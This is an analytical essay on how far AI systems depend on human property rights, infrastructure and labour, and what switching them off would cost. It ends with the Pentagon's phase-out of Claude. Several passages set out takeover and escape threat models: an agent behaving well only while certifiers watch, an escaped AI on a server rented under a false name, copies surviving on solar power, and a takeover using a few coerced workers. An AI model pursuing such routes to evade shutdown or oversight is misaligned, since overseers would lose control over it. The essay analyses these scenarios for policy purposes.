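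In the model, a user, the company that provides the agent, and the platform that hosts the account each invest before they bargain. The user sets up her workflow, the provider adapts the agent to the platform, and the platform builds its infrastructure and security. Together these investments produce a surplus, but automated use brings risks such as fraud, privacy leaks and heavy load. These risks shrink as the provider invests more. The parties then divide the net gain by the Shapley value, which gives each party the average of what it adds across all the orders in which the three could have joined.

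Under Platform Control, the platform can refuse any agent, so the user and provider can achieve nothing together without its cooperation. If talks fail under User Control, they can still obtain a reduced surplus because the platform is not allowed to refuse. This improves their bargaining position, and Zhang and Xu show that, under their assumptions, both invest at least as much as under Platform Control.

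Under User Control, the provider generally does too little to improve safety, because at the margin it receives only a third of the benefit of reducing risk but pays the whole cost. Zhang and Xu therefore propose Certified Delegation, under which the platform must admit an agent that meets a published risk standard and may refuse one that does not. The table gives their baseline simulation, in which the best possible level of investment by the provider is 1.89.

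| Regime | Who decides whether an agent may enter | Provider's investment | Welfare lost, compared with the best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Control | The platform | 1.01 | 19.5% |
| User Control | The user | 1.08 | 17.5% |
| Certified Delegation | The user if the agent meets the standard, otherwise the platform | 1.96 | 9.5% |

Moving from Platform Control to User Control changes surprisingly little. Certification improves outcomes mostly by requiring the provider to invest more to qualify. The best standard in this simulation requires more than the provider would choose to do on its own, so Zhang and Xu suggest that it might need subsidies or other inducements. In all 14 variants of the model, the provider invested less under Platform Control than under User Control, and certification did better than both in 13.

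Zhang and Xu chose these parameters to illustrate the mechanism and did not estimate them from any real platform. Some of the printed figures do not match the model's equations. For the best possible investments, the stated formula gives an output of about 16.8, but the paper's table lists 12.39. Recalculating welfare from the printed investments leaves the three regimes in the same order, but the percentages are not reliable measurements.

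The model also does not cover AI takeover. The agent has no aims of its own, and the provider is an ordinary firm that wants a larger payoff. The model is relevant because the power to withdraw access lowers the value of that access even when every agent is honest, which gives users and providers a reason to seek limits on that power. Certified Delegation would restrict the platform's right to refuse access but leave the user's right to revoke it. If a platform would withdraw access eleven times a year on average and a user once, eliminating the platform's withdrawals would raise the value of access that yields $1 million a year from $0.08 million to $0.95 million.

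The platform could still suspend an agent that broke the rules, so the real gain would be smaller. Zhang and Xu accept that certifiers will mistakenly give some unsafe agents protected access, so they want monitoring and suspension to continue after certification. Such a scheme would struggle with an agent that behaved well only while certifiers were examining it, because the platform would need evidence of a breach before it could shut the agent out.

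## Whether human property is any harder to take away

Valuing an owned resource at b/r assumes that nobody will ever take it away, and no human owner can count on that. A bank balance is a debt the bank has promised to pay. A share is an entry in a register, and a land title is useful because a court will order a trespasser out and the police will enforce the order. If banks, registries, courts and police all stopped honouring a person's claims, that person would keep only what they could defend, so most people possess very little under a strict definition of possession.

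Grace's average American can order drinks from across the oceans only while many other people cooperate. This dependence is a problem for the argument that AI systems are weak because everything they use is borrowed. A sceptic who makes that argument has to explain why the permission behind human property is harder to withdraw than the permission behind borrowing.

### Hume and Hohfeld on what an owner has

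The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume thought of property as a convention. *Self-Interest and Social Order in Classical Liberalism* quotes a passage from his *Treatise of Human Nature* in which the members of a society make their belongings secure by leaving one another in peaceful enjoyment of what each has acquired. On this account, no single person grants permission to own something, so no single person can revoke it. One administrator can revoke database access for the furniture maker's purchasing agent, whereas a householder's title depends on the habits of millions of people, mostly strangers.

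Hume thought that rulers depend on other people in much the same way. He argues in *Of the First Principles of Government* that force is always on the side of the governed, so rulers, even despots, have only opinion to support them. Kingston University's *David Hume*, a synopsis of his essays, lists belief in the right to property among the three kinds of opinion that support governments. A ruler who seized property indiscriminately would therefore undermine part of his own support.

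This protects people as a group better than it protects any individual. In another essay, Hume observes that the sultan could take any individual's life and fortune but could not impose new taxes on his subjects, while the king of France could tax as he pleased but would find it dangerous to attack individuals.

In *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913), the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished four things that people loosely call rights. A landowner has a *claim* that her neighbours keep off, which means they have a duty to do so. She has a *privilege* to walk on the land, because she has no duty to stay away. She has a *power* to sell it, which changes other people's legal position as well as her own. And she has an *immunity*, because a neighbour cannot sell it for her. Later lawyers described ownership as a bundle of such relations, some of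 which a person can hold without the others.

The purchasing agent has something like a privilege without an immunity, because the administrator can change its permissions at any time. Strictly, it has no legal entitlements, because the law does not treat it as a person. An owner's immunity is limited. A court can transfer her land to a creditor, and most states can take property for public use.

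### Russia's reserves and Repsol's oil company

Within days of the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze the assets they held from Russia's central bank. The freeze covered about €260 billion, according to Meduza's *Russia's central bank sues Belgian clearinghouse Euroclear over frozen assets* (2025). Roughly €190 billion of it was at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for other institutions. A freeze blocks transactions without transferring ownership, as Eyes on Europe's *Belgium's frozen billions, still unspent four years later* explains. In Hohfeld's terms, the central bank kept its title but lost its power to sell and its privilege of using the money.

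The European Union made its freeze on Russian assets indefinite on 12 December 2025 (Kyiv School of Economics, *Reparations Loan Legal Analysis*, 2025). That same month, member states set aside a companion plan to use cash from the frozen assets to lend Ukraine up to €210 billion (Giumelli, *Russia's Frozen Assets*, 2026). At the end of September 2026, Euroclear still held €204 billion of sanctioned Russian assets and had passed on €8 billion of the earnings for Ukraine's benefit (Kyiv Independent, *Russia's legal siege over assets continues*, 2026). EU leaders ended a summit on 27 November 2026 without agreeing on a €45 billion loan to Ukraine, and the use of the Russian assets remained in dispute (The Straits Times, *Fractured EU leaves Ukraine hanging as $64b loan talks stall*, 2026).

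Russia has been unable to use its money for nearly five years, but the EU has not taken the principal, so Russia's claim still has some value. The G7 countries have said that the assets will stay frozen until Russia ends the war and pays for the damage, according to a European Parliament briefing, EPRS (2025). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, a sum returned after ten years without interest would have been worth about 61 per cent of its face value on the day of the freeze. The claim would be worth much less if Russia first had to pay the whole amount to Ukraine.

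Part of the reason for leaving the principal alone is that other owners might conclude their own assets are unsafe. Edwin De Pauw, a managing director at Euroclear, told a European Parliament hearing on 19 November 2026 that market participants had raised questions about Europe's protection of assets. He warned that frightening them could make it more expensive to attract capital, according to the Kyiv Independent's *'No viable suggestions' on Russian assets yet, Belgium's Euroclear tells European Parliament* (2026). Euroclear has its own interest in this, since it would face the legal claims. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) reports that the Russian central bank sued Euroclear in Moscow for about €200 billion and won, although Euroclear is contesting the claim.

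An owner can also lose title and receive some compensation. In 2012 Argentina expropriated 51 per cent of the oil company YPF from Repsol, a Spanish firm. Repsol sought $10.5 billion and settled in 2014 for $5 billion in Argentine government bonds, so payment still depended on the government that had taken the shares. Argentina had reasons to pay something, because Repsol could bring an arbitration claim and Argentina wanted foreign partners to develop its shale fields.

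### What people keep when they lose property

Both owners had legal standing, meaning a court or tribunal would hear them. Both also had allies with something to lose, whether a government or other investors. These advantages did not prevent either seizure, but afterwards they made it expensive and left the owner with a claim to bargain over.

The purchasing agent has none of this. If the developer stops running it, the agent cannot sue or ask for compensation. The furniture maker might have a claim for breach of contract, but it would receive any damages itself. People who rely on an AI system might be its allies, but their interest would be in the service, and a replacement model might satisfy them just as well.

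Legal differences aside, a person whose bank account is frozen can still think, complain, borrow from a friend and look for a lawyer, whereas an AI system that loses its compute stops thinking and cannot respond to the loss unless it has a copy running elsewhere. A frozen bank account is more like an agent's cancelled payment card. Cutting off an agent's compute is closer to putting a person into a coma, since the agent may resume if somebody keeps its weights and later decides to run them.

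To imprison or kill a person, somebody has to find them and use force, and most legal systems treat that as far more serious than a dispute over property. A cloud provider, by contrast, can end an AI system's computing job because a bill is overdue. Most of the other differences between people and AI systems as owners come from law and politics, and legislators could narrow them by giving AI systems rights. This difference would remain for as long as the system ran on hardware that somebody else could switch off.

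### If AI systems enforced the rules

Hume's argument about rulers assumes that the governed have force on their side. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI might make that assumption false. States now rely on their citizens for taxes, labour, soldiers and police. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security services, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside during a coup. If AI systems produced most of the taxable wealth and did most of the policing, a government would lose much less by neglecting its citizens. AI systems that drafted and interpreted the laws might also make them too complex for people to use without AI help.

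Kulveit and colleagues compare this to "rentier states", which live on oil revenue and tend to answer less to their citizens because they don't need to tax them. The comparison is suggestive, but oil revenue doesn't always have this effect. Norway is still a democracy despite its oil wealth, though it had democratic institutions before it found the oil. Existing oil states also rely on human officials and police, so none of them is a test of the part of the argument about force.

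In such a world, a land title would be valid only as long as the machines honoured it. The sceptics' argument would then apply to people, who would hold their resources only with the machines' permission.

### Assadi's argument that AIs would leave human property alone

The writer Guive Assadi thinks that AIs might honour human property even then, out of self-interest. In *The case for AI property rights*, he notes that the other 49 American states could expropriate Alaska, whose wealth outside federal property is roughly $1 trillion. They have the votes to amend the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks they don't do it mainly because everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. His example is Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned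 crops. In a later interview he said industrial output fell by 80 per cent, though Russia was also fighting a civil war.

Assadi argues that if AIs owned property, they too would risk losing it. An AI that watched others dispossess humans would have to consider that it might be next. On this view, people would not need to do anything useful to be protected. Even if they lived entirely on rents and dividends, taking those away would weaken the rule that protected the AIs' own assets.

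Assadi says that the argument works only if AIs would lose more than they gained by switching to another rule, and he considers three alternatives. The first is property only for a single dominant AI, which would have no other agents to reassure. He thinks this is unlikely because he gives only a 5 to 10 per cent chance to a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve themselves very rapidly on a fixed stock of chips. The second is property only for AIs with superhuman abilities to coordinate. He replies that even perfectly rational parties fail to reach agreements when they have private information or cannot commit to future behaviour.

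The third alternative is that only AIs hold property. Assadi answers that most natural divisions between groups do not lead to war, and that AIs who entered the economy gradually would join organisations that include people. He accepts that the danger would be greater if a powerful and clearly separate society of AIs met human society suddenly, as British settlers met the Tasmanians. His argument therefore depends on both a slow transition and a large number of AIs. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI developers.

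In *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, the interviewer, Filan, objected that AIs that still produced something could take property from owners who produced nothing, and feel quite safe from one another. Assadi replied that the less capable AIs would expect newer ones to make them obsolete too, while they still had savings to protect, so a rule allowing such seizures would eventually threaten them. Filan suggested that AIs might be easier to upgrade than people, in which case they would have less to fear from obsolescence.

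Hume would probably have sided with Filan. In *Of Justice*, he imagines rational creatures who live among people but are too weak ever to make people feel their resentment. He thinks people would owe such creatures gentle treatment, but not justice, and that the creatures could own only what people let them keep. Property as a convention depends on each party having something to fear or gain from the others. In Assadi's account, people who had lost both their economic value and their ability to resist would depend on the AIs' fear of each other.

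### How much fear would be enough

The formula for revocable access gives a rough idea of how strong that fear would have to be. Suppose AIs own assets worth A and people own assets worth P, all perfectly secure. If the AIs took everything people owned, they would hold A + P, but each would now expect to lose its property at a rate of h a year. Their holdings would then be worth (A + P) × r/(r + h), which is more than A only if P/A is greater than h/r.

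At a discount rate of 5 per cent, if people owned as much as the AIs did, the AIs would profit from the seizure unless it raised the annual hazard by at least 5 percentage points. If people owned 1 per cent as much, a rise of 0.05 points would deter it. Assadi's mechanism therefore protects a small human share better than a large one, and it is weakest while people still own most property. That might also be when AIs are least able to seize it. Including the cost of fighting and the investment that others would abandon, which the calculation leaves out, would strengthen his case.

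If the AIs were confident that a rule against humans would never extend to them, h would stay at zero and any seizure would benefit them. The Russian case offers some evidence on how far fear of confiscation spreads. De Pauw's warning is an example of Assadi's mechanism, and so far the EU has not confiscated the principal. But years of freezing a central bank's reserves have not driven other investors out, and the Kyiv Independent reported record business income at Euroclear. Most investors do not plan to invade a neighbour, so they can assume that the precedent does not apply to them. AIs might just as easily assume that a rule against humans would not apply to them, because they are not human.

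### Losing influence while keeping title

Assadi's argument is about violent expropriation. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control without anyone stealing from them. In their milder scenario, people stay rich in absolute terms, but AI systems make a growing share of economic decisions, and most activity comes to serve purposes unrelated to human needs. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford necessities.

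Rising land prices would enrich landowners, so secure property rights would protect them for some time. Those rights would do nothing for people who owned little and had lived on their wages. Governments could support these people, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that the state would then have economic leverage over its citizens instead of depending on them for revenue.

Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes the same loss of mutual dependence, but with human elites controlling the machines. Elites who no longer needed workers or soldiers would have little reason to pay for public education or a basic income. Carvalho presents this as an extreme possibility, not a forecast. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that these scenarios assume uninterrupted AI progress while people lose influence. If progress stalled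 while states still needed human workers and police, much of the dependence Hume described would remain.

In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Philip Trammell and Anson Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, a research organisation, compare ways of sharing wealth after AI has replaced most labour. They rank the schemes by how much control they give citizens over the capital itself. The last column below shows who could withdraw the benefit.

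| Scheme | What citizens control | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | Nothing | The owners of the machines |
| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates firms | The government, or firms that escape its taxes |
| Sovereign wealth fund | The same votes, for a government that also owns shares | The government, or whoever enforces shareholders' rights |
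| Universal basic capital | Their own shares, with dividends and perhaps votes | Whoever keeps the registers and enforces shareholders' rights |
| Universal basic capital with kill switches | Shares, plus a device that can redirect, stop or destroy equipment | Whoever can disable the device or seize the equipment |

Trammell and Ho suggest that a basic income could last because taxpayers support a legal system that punishes anyone who stops contributing. Developed countries already make large transfers to people whose labour has little market value, including many who are elderly or disabled. This precedent is weaker than it looks, since elderly people vote and have working relatives, and most working people expect to be old one day. Assadi hopes AIs will share that last motive.

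Trammell and Ho include kill switches as the extreme case, and they acknowledge that fitting destruction devices to critical infrastructure carries immense risks. A kill switch would replace the threat that workers now make when they strike. It would also give citizens some practical control that did not depend on a court, although a citizen who could stop a power station might still be unable to run it. The machines' operators would have a strong incentive to remove the switch, so people would need some way to check that it still worked.

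## How far AI systems depend on infrastructure that people run

A power station also stops if the people who run it stay at home. An AI system running on its electricity would then stop too, even if nobody had the legal right or the practical means to switch the system off. Even outright possession of a server is therefore of little use without people who keep the electricity on.

An AI system can depend on people in three ways. It may need the consent of a particular principal, as the furniture maker's purchasing agent does. It may need some people, though nobody in particular, to be willing to work for pay or under its direction. Or it may need human labour, willing or not. If the purchasing agent moved to a server rented under a false name, it would no longer need the furniture maker's consent. It would still need the hosting company's technicians to be willing to keep the server running,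 though they would not know whom they were working for. Even a system that could force technicians to work would still depend on their labour.

### How soon a stoppage would matter

Some supplies keep existing copies of a model running, while others matter mostly for making more. These are rough estimates of how soon there would be an effect if people stopped providing each one.

| Supply | Effect on copies already running | Effect on growth |
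|---|---|---|
| Cooling | Minutes | Minutes |
| Grid electricity | One to three days, while diesel lasts | The same |
| Network | Immediate for outside work, none for computation inside the building | Immediate |
| Road transport | Days if the site is on generators, otherwise months | Days or weeks |
| Replacement parts | Months to years | Months |
| New chips | Several years | Months |
| Mining and refining | Several years | Months, once chip plants use up their stocks |

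When the grid fails, batteries typically power a data centre for a few minutes while diesel generators start. Operators commonly store enough fuel for one to three days. A site that draws 100 megawatts would burn roughly 650,000 litres a day, enough to fill about twenty road tankers, so it would soon need drivers and a working refinery.

A cooling failure leaves even less time, because densely packed AI servers overheat within minutes if the pumps stop. Cooling can also take millions of gallons of water a day, according to the IMF's *Inside the AI-Led Resource Race* (2025), and that water comes from waterworks that other people run.

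Failures in these shared services can do more damage than failures in the chips. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) examines Delta, a research computer in Illinois with 1,168 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. None of Delta's eight system-wide outages in about two and a half years came from a GPU error. Three came from the network, two from the file system, two from maintenance and one from a tornado that disturbed the power supply.

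### Broken hardware

GPUs often fail in large training runs. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training the models, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. Meta attributed about 78 per cent to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that a training job on a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour if each network link lasted five years on average.

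For a system that only had to keep running, the hardware would be less fragile than these figures suggest. In training, thousands of GPUs work in step, so one fault can halt them all. A finished model can often run on a single server with eight GPUs. If each GPU had one link, and each link failed on average once every five years, as above, that server would lose a link about every seven and a half months, and copies of the model on other servers would keep running.

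Software can also deal with many faults. According to *Leto* (2026), 22.7 per cent of failures across 19 large training jobs at ByteDance ended with a restart on the same hardware. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs. Ten produced a GPU error code, and the standard response to each code was a restart, a reset or a reboot. An AI system that controlled the data centre's management software could do all of these itself.

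Much of the remaining automation works around broken hardware but doesn't repair it. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) found 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers on a training job with about 32,000 GPUs, or about nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. In many cases software found the faulty server and removed it from the job, but someone then has to go to the rack to repair it.

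*SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster where software resolved 43 per cent of hardware failures without human help in March and 98 per cent in July, but repair times still depended mainly on when outside companies could service the chips. The simulations in *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) assume that recovery from a hardware failure takes three to five days, which the paper says may be too short for parts in high demand.

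If nobody made repairs, a cluster would shrink slowly. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, and many of those failures needed repair by the vendor. The table shows how much of a cluster would be left at a constant rate of permanent loss. The 1 per cent row applies if IBM's lower rate is right and half of the failures are permanent.

| Permanent loss per month | Left after 1 year | Left after 3 years | Left after 5 years |
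|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89% | 70% | 55% |
| 2% | 78% | 48% | 30% |
| 5% | 54% | 16% | 5% |

A post on the blog of the research group AI Impacts puts the life of a GPU at about five to seven years. If that is an average, between 1.2 and 1.7 per cent of GPUs would fail each month, which is near the top of the table. Machines that could move parts from one broken server to another would make the cluster last longer, but a single failed transformer could stop it on the first day. An AI system that lost all human help would therefore have to secure its power within days, though it would have years to replace its chips.

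### Chip plants, mines and concrete

Replacing the chips means reproducing a long supply chain. A map by Globaia shows 109 critical stages in 15 countries. A single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply at 32 of those stages. China refines 80 to 90 per cent of the world's silicon, gallium and rare earths, according to the IMF, and it has restricted exports of gallium since 2023. One government can therefore hold up chip-making even if every worker in the chain is willing to continue.

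AI systems depend on many workers who know nothing about chips. Data centres cannot open without electricians, pipefitters and welders, and *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge*, from the American think tank CSIS, lists skilled labour among the constraints on expansion. In June 2026, a strike by ready-mixed concrete drivers in South Korea disrupted work on major semiconductor construction sites, according to Chen (2026), in *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*. Even an AI system that had mastered lithography would still have needed people or machines to deliver the concrete.

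### Cotra and Lee on self-sufficient AI

In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, now at the AI evaluation organisation METR, calls a population of AI systems "self-sufficient" if it could keep copying itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. Such a population would need no human labour, but it would need robots, power plants, mines and chip factories already in place, as well as clever software. An AI that could in principle run a power station would not count if people still ran all of them.

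In 2026 Cotra debated this milestone with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 to 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

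Cotra and Lee disagree first about why humanoid robots, which companies already make by the thousand, aren't very useful. Cotra mostly blames their AI, as she does with early self-driving cars, and expects AI progress to help, while Lee mostly blames their hardware. Robots can dance, but picking something up without crushing it takes the right force, which a human hand judges with a great many touch sensors. Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentioned that robot hands might get round this by combining different sensors, just as self-driving cars make up for poor cameras with radar and lidar.

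Lee later conceded that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if people redesigned machines with, say, bigger knobs. That suggests his forecast depends more on reliability and repair than on hands. A human body can work for decades, whereas he imagines a robot that goes back to the factory after a week because an elbow motor has worn out.

Repair matters so much to self-sufficiency because it can use up the robots' labor. Suppose robots repair one another and each works for a week between breakdowns. If each repair takes one robot a day, a seventh of the working robots are always busy with repairs. If it takes a week, all of them are, and none is left to mine or build anything. Doubling the number of robots doesn't help, because it also doubles the breakdowns.

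Cotra asked whether a clear trend of robot production doubling every year would be enough to extrapolate from. If factories made 10,000 robots in the first year and doubled output annually, and no robot wore out, there would be about 10 million after ten years and 100 million during the fourteenth. Cotra thinks an AI civilisation of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, so this rate would fit her forecast. Lee talks about 100 million to a billion robots, and expects that reaching that number will take ten to twenty years from a working prototype, which he doesn't think exists yet.

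Lee's evidence comes mostly from other robots. Six years before the debate, he thought Starship's wheeled robots, which deliver lunch along pavements, would soon be everywhere. The company has grown, but the robots are still not everywhere, and he couldn't say exactly why. Thin profit margins were probably part of the reason. There is far more money in chips than in lunch deliveries, so the comparison may make automation of chip plants look slower than it will be. It is a better guide to the mines and crawl spaces further up the supply chain, where the rewards for automation are smaller.

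### What chip workers know

Lee also asked what would happen if everyone who works in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things that nobody has written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from malfunctioning. AI Impacts makes a similar point and adds that other organisations have found this expertise hard to copy.

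Cotra answered that companies will train AI systems on this knowledge because automating the work is profitable, and that more capable systems will learn unfamiliar tasks quickly by reading, experimenting and doing them badly at first. Lee doubted the profit motive, since a plant might run no faster without its workers. Cotra replied that AI companies need many more plants than exist, and Collier noted that attempts to build them in the United States run short of trained staff.

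Lee's thought experiment removes everyone overnight, but Cotra expects AI systems to work beside the engineers for years before any such removal. If that happens, the AI systems will already have learned much of what the engineers know. If AI takes over only the routine work and leaves unusual faults to people, Lee's objection remains strong. Cotra wants someone to map which jobs in the supply chain people still do and track how the number changes.

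### How many people an AI would need

An AI system could rely on far fewer people than AI systems do today and still not be self-sufficient. Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. She asked Lee whether a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces, directed by an AI and working alongside millions of robots, might eventually be enough.

Lee thinks an AI could direct a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, but it would need tens of millions of people. He wasn't sure of the number and said it might be anywhere from millions to hundreds of millions. Machines may do 99 per cent of a task and still need a person for the rest, and that person has to be in the right place. If a mine in Chile needs someone for an hour a day, a spare worker in Taiwan can't help.

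The size of this workforce affects what kind of cooperation an AI would need. Tens of millions of workers need food, housing, shops and some sort of government, so an AI that relied on them would need most of a functioning economy. Cotra says that if the number fell to a few thousand, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors might be enough for a takeover. That could happen long before self-sufficiency, and she thinks such intermediate milestones may be more useful to policymakers.

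There might also be a route that needs few robots. Cotra imagines very capable systems directing laboratory work to develop tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee accepts that enough clever AI would probably find a way, but thinks it might take decades.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) argues that hardly anyone has worked out how difficult such technologies would be to develop. The only public attempt it identifies that makes explicit assumptions about AI is Damon Binder's design for a simple solar power system that could double in size within weeks. The design assumes plenty of robot labour, so it doesn't answer Lee's objection.

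### Whether dependence keeps people safe

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone today would also destroy itself, because the grid would fail and nobody could replace its chips. To be sure of surviving, it would have to practise running a power grid and a chip plant beforehand, which people could spot much more easily than a hidden intention. The argument assumes that the AI cares about the long term, so it doesn't apply to a system indifferent to its own survival.

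One commenter objects that the post never tries to solve the problem from the AI's side. Other defenders of takeover scenarios suggest that a few copies could survive on solar panels while robots scavenge chips from abandoned buildings. A top-end AI chip and its share of the server draw a little over a kilowatt, about what fifteen household panels with batteries supply on average around the clock. A small group of machines might therefore outlast the grid and have years to rebuild. Relying on this would be a large gamble for a system that could instead keep the economy running and wait.

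AI systems' dependence on human workers protects much less against a takeover that leaves people alive than against one that kills them. Planned Obsolescence notes that AI systems might rule the world while people still did important physical work for them. Despots also depend on their subjects, as Hume argued, yet many have kept power for decades. Workers can bring such a ruler down by refusing to work, but only if they know what they are supporting and can act together.

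Samsung's workers came close to such a refusal in May 2026, though their dispute was over pay. More than 48,000 of them, mostly in memory chips, threatened to strike for 18 days during a worldwide shortage. Hours before the strike was due to start, the company agreed to lift its cap on bonuses and share 10.5 per cent of a measure of profit with its chip division, as Liu and Seo (2026) report in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*. The workers had leverage over the supply of AI hardware, and they used it to get better pay for continuing to produce that hardware.

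They also faced legal limits. A South Korean court had ordered that a strike must not spoil production materials, with fines of 100 million won a day for each of the two main unions, according to Reuters' *Samsung Electronics, union hold last-ditch talks to avert strike* (2026). The government could also have used emergency arbitration to ban industrial action for 30 days. Any AI system that relied on those chips would have benefited from these measures without doing anything. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) says that within weeks of the deal, the largest union had reportedly lost so many members that it no longer represented a majority.

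Workers would find it hard to stop a dangerous AI by refusing to maintain its hardware. A technician who replaces a fan can't tell whether the server is running payroll software or an AI system that has escaped its operator's control. If she suspected an escaped AI and refused the job, she would lose her wages, and somebody else could replace the fan.

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), predicts that people will willingly hand critical infrastructure to AI and then fail to agree on a shutdown. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would endanger lives and cost tens of millions of dollars, and President Hoover led a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights instead. People would accept greater losses to stop a real threat, but the essay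 argues that they would first have to agree that the threat was real.

That is a strong objection to any plan that needs a whole country to stop work at once. Stopping one data centre takes far fewer people, and the crew of a single substation might be enough. But if the AI had copies in many places, each crew would have to decide to stop, and a crew that kept working could expect to be paid.

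## Systems that organisations cannot easily switch off

An organisation's managers can order the removal of an AI system without a strike or a national agreement. But they then have to find another way to do the system's work, and they may keep running a system they have doubts about to avoid the expense and effort.

### When removal is worth the cost

Suppose a system will cause serious harm with probability p if it stays on. Let L be the loss if the harm happens, and C the cost of removing the system. Leaving it on has an expected cost of p × L. Removing it costs C for certain, even if nothing would have gone wrong. An organisation that wants to minimise its expected losses should therefore switch the system off when

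pL > C, or equivalently p > C/L

If removal costs $1 billion and the harm would cost $50 billion, p must exceed 2 per cent.

Much of the harm from a dangerous system could fall on outsiders, so the organisation that pays to remove it may bear only part of the loss. The table shows how high p must be for a total loss of $50 billion.

| Removal cost (C) | If the organisation bears the whole loss | If it bears a tenth of the loss |
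|---|---|---|
| $0.1 billion | 0.2% | 2% |
| $1 billion | 2% | 20% |
| $5 billion | 10% | Never worthwhile |
| $25 billion | 50% | Never worthwhile |

A manager who considers only the organisation's own losses could reasonably keep a system that the public would want removed. Courts can narrow the gap between the organisation's losses and the public's by making organisations pay for harm to others, but a firm worth less than $50 billion would go bankrupt before paying in full.

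The rule assumes that removing the system ends the danger. If half the danger would remain, perhaps because other copies are running elsewhere, the 2 per cent threshold doubles to 4 per cent. The rule also assumes that somebody can tell a 1 per cent probability from a 3 per cent one. People usually have to guess, and those who would have to do the system's work by hand have a reason to guess low.

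C is usually small when an organisation first installs an AI system, because the staff still know how to work without it. C grows as they leave or get out of practice. Once the furniture maker has let go the last employee who knew its suppliers, it can replace its purchasing agent only by hiring a buyer and waiting while the buyer learns. By then, other software may also depend on the agent. For example, a stock program may send orders in a form only the agent can read, and somebody would have to rebuild that link. In medicine or defence, a replacement may also need official approval before use.

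Having a substitute ready can greatly reduce the cost of switching off an AI system. Suppose a hospital group would spend $20 million on a replacement and lose $10 million for each month without one. A six-month gap would bring the total cost to $80 million, but if an approved substitute could start the same day, the total would be only $20 million. Keeping a substitute ready costs money every year, so managers who never expect to need it will be tempted to cancel it.

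An organisation can also avoid the gap by keeping the old system until the new one is ready, but it bears the risk for longer. Suppose abrupt removal would cost $3 billion, a six-month phase-out would cost $0.5 billion, and L is still $50 billion. At a 4 per cent yearly probability of harm, six more months add an expected loss of about $1 billion, so the phase-out is cheaper at $1.5 billion in total. If the yearly probability is above roughly 10 per cent, abrupt removal is cheaper.

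### The Pentagon and Claude

In 2026 the US Department of Defense phased out Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic that many of its staff wanted to keep. Claude was the first advanced language model on the department's classified networks. Analysts used it mainly to sort and summarise intelligence, often through the Maven Smart System, a data and targeting platform run by the defence contractor Palantir. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, describes Claude as closer to a chatbot than to an autonomous agent. It was not connected to anything that could launch a weapon.

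The US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic would not allow its use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the talks collapsed. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a six-month limit for phasing out Anthropic's products. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the US military used Claude in the war.

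In a memo dated 6 March, the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, including those for nuclear weapons and missile defence (CBS News, *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Contractors had the same time to stop using the products on defence work. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for mission-critical work where "no viable alternative exists".

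Many users resisted. In a March Reuters report carried by Air Force Times, a Pentagon technologist said some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline. This made sense for the agency, because if it removed Claude promptly and the ban then ended, it would have paid both to remove Claude and to bring it back.

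The same report describes most of the costs that make up C. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, two to three times as long as the deadline allowed. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven because it had used Anthropic's coding tool to create some of the workflows. Some staff who had used Claude to search large datasets went back to doing it by hand in Microsoft Excel, which was slower.

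According to Scientific American, swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who rely on the old one takes far longer. Over months of use, they learn which prompts work badly and which answers to double-check. A new model makes different mistakes, and Kahn worried that people would keep checking for Claude's mistakes instead.

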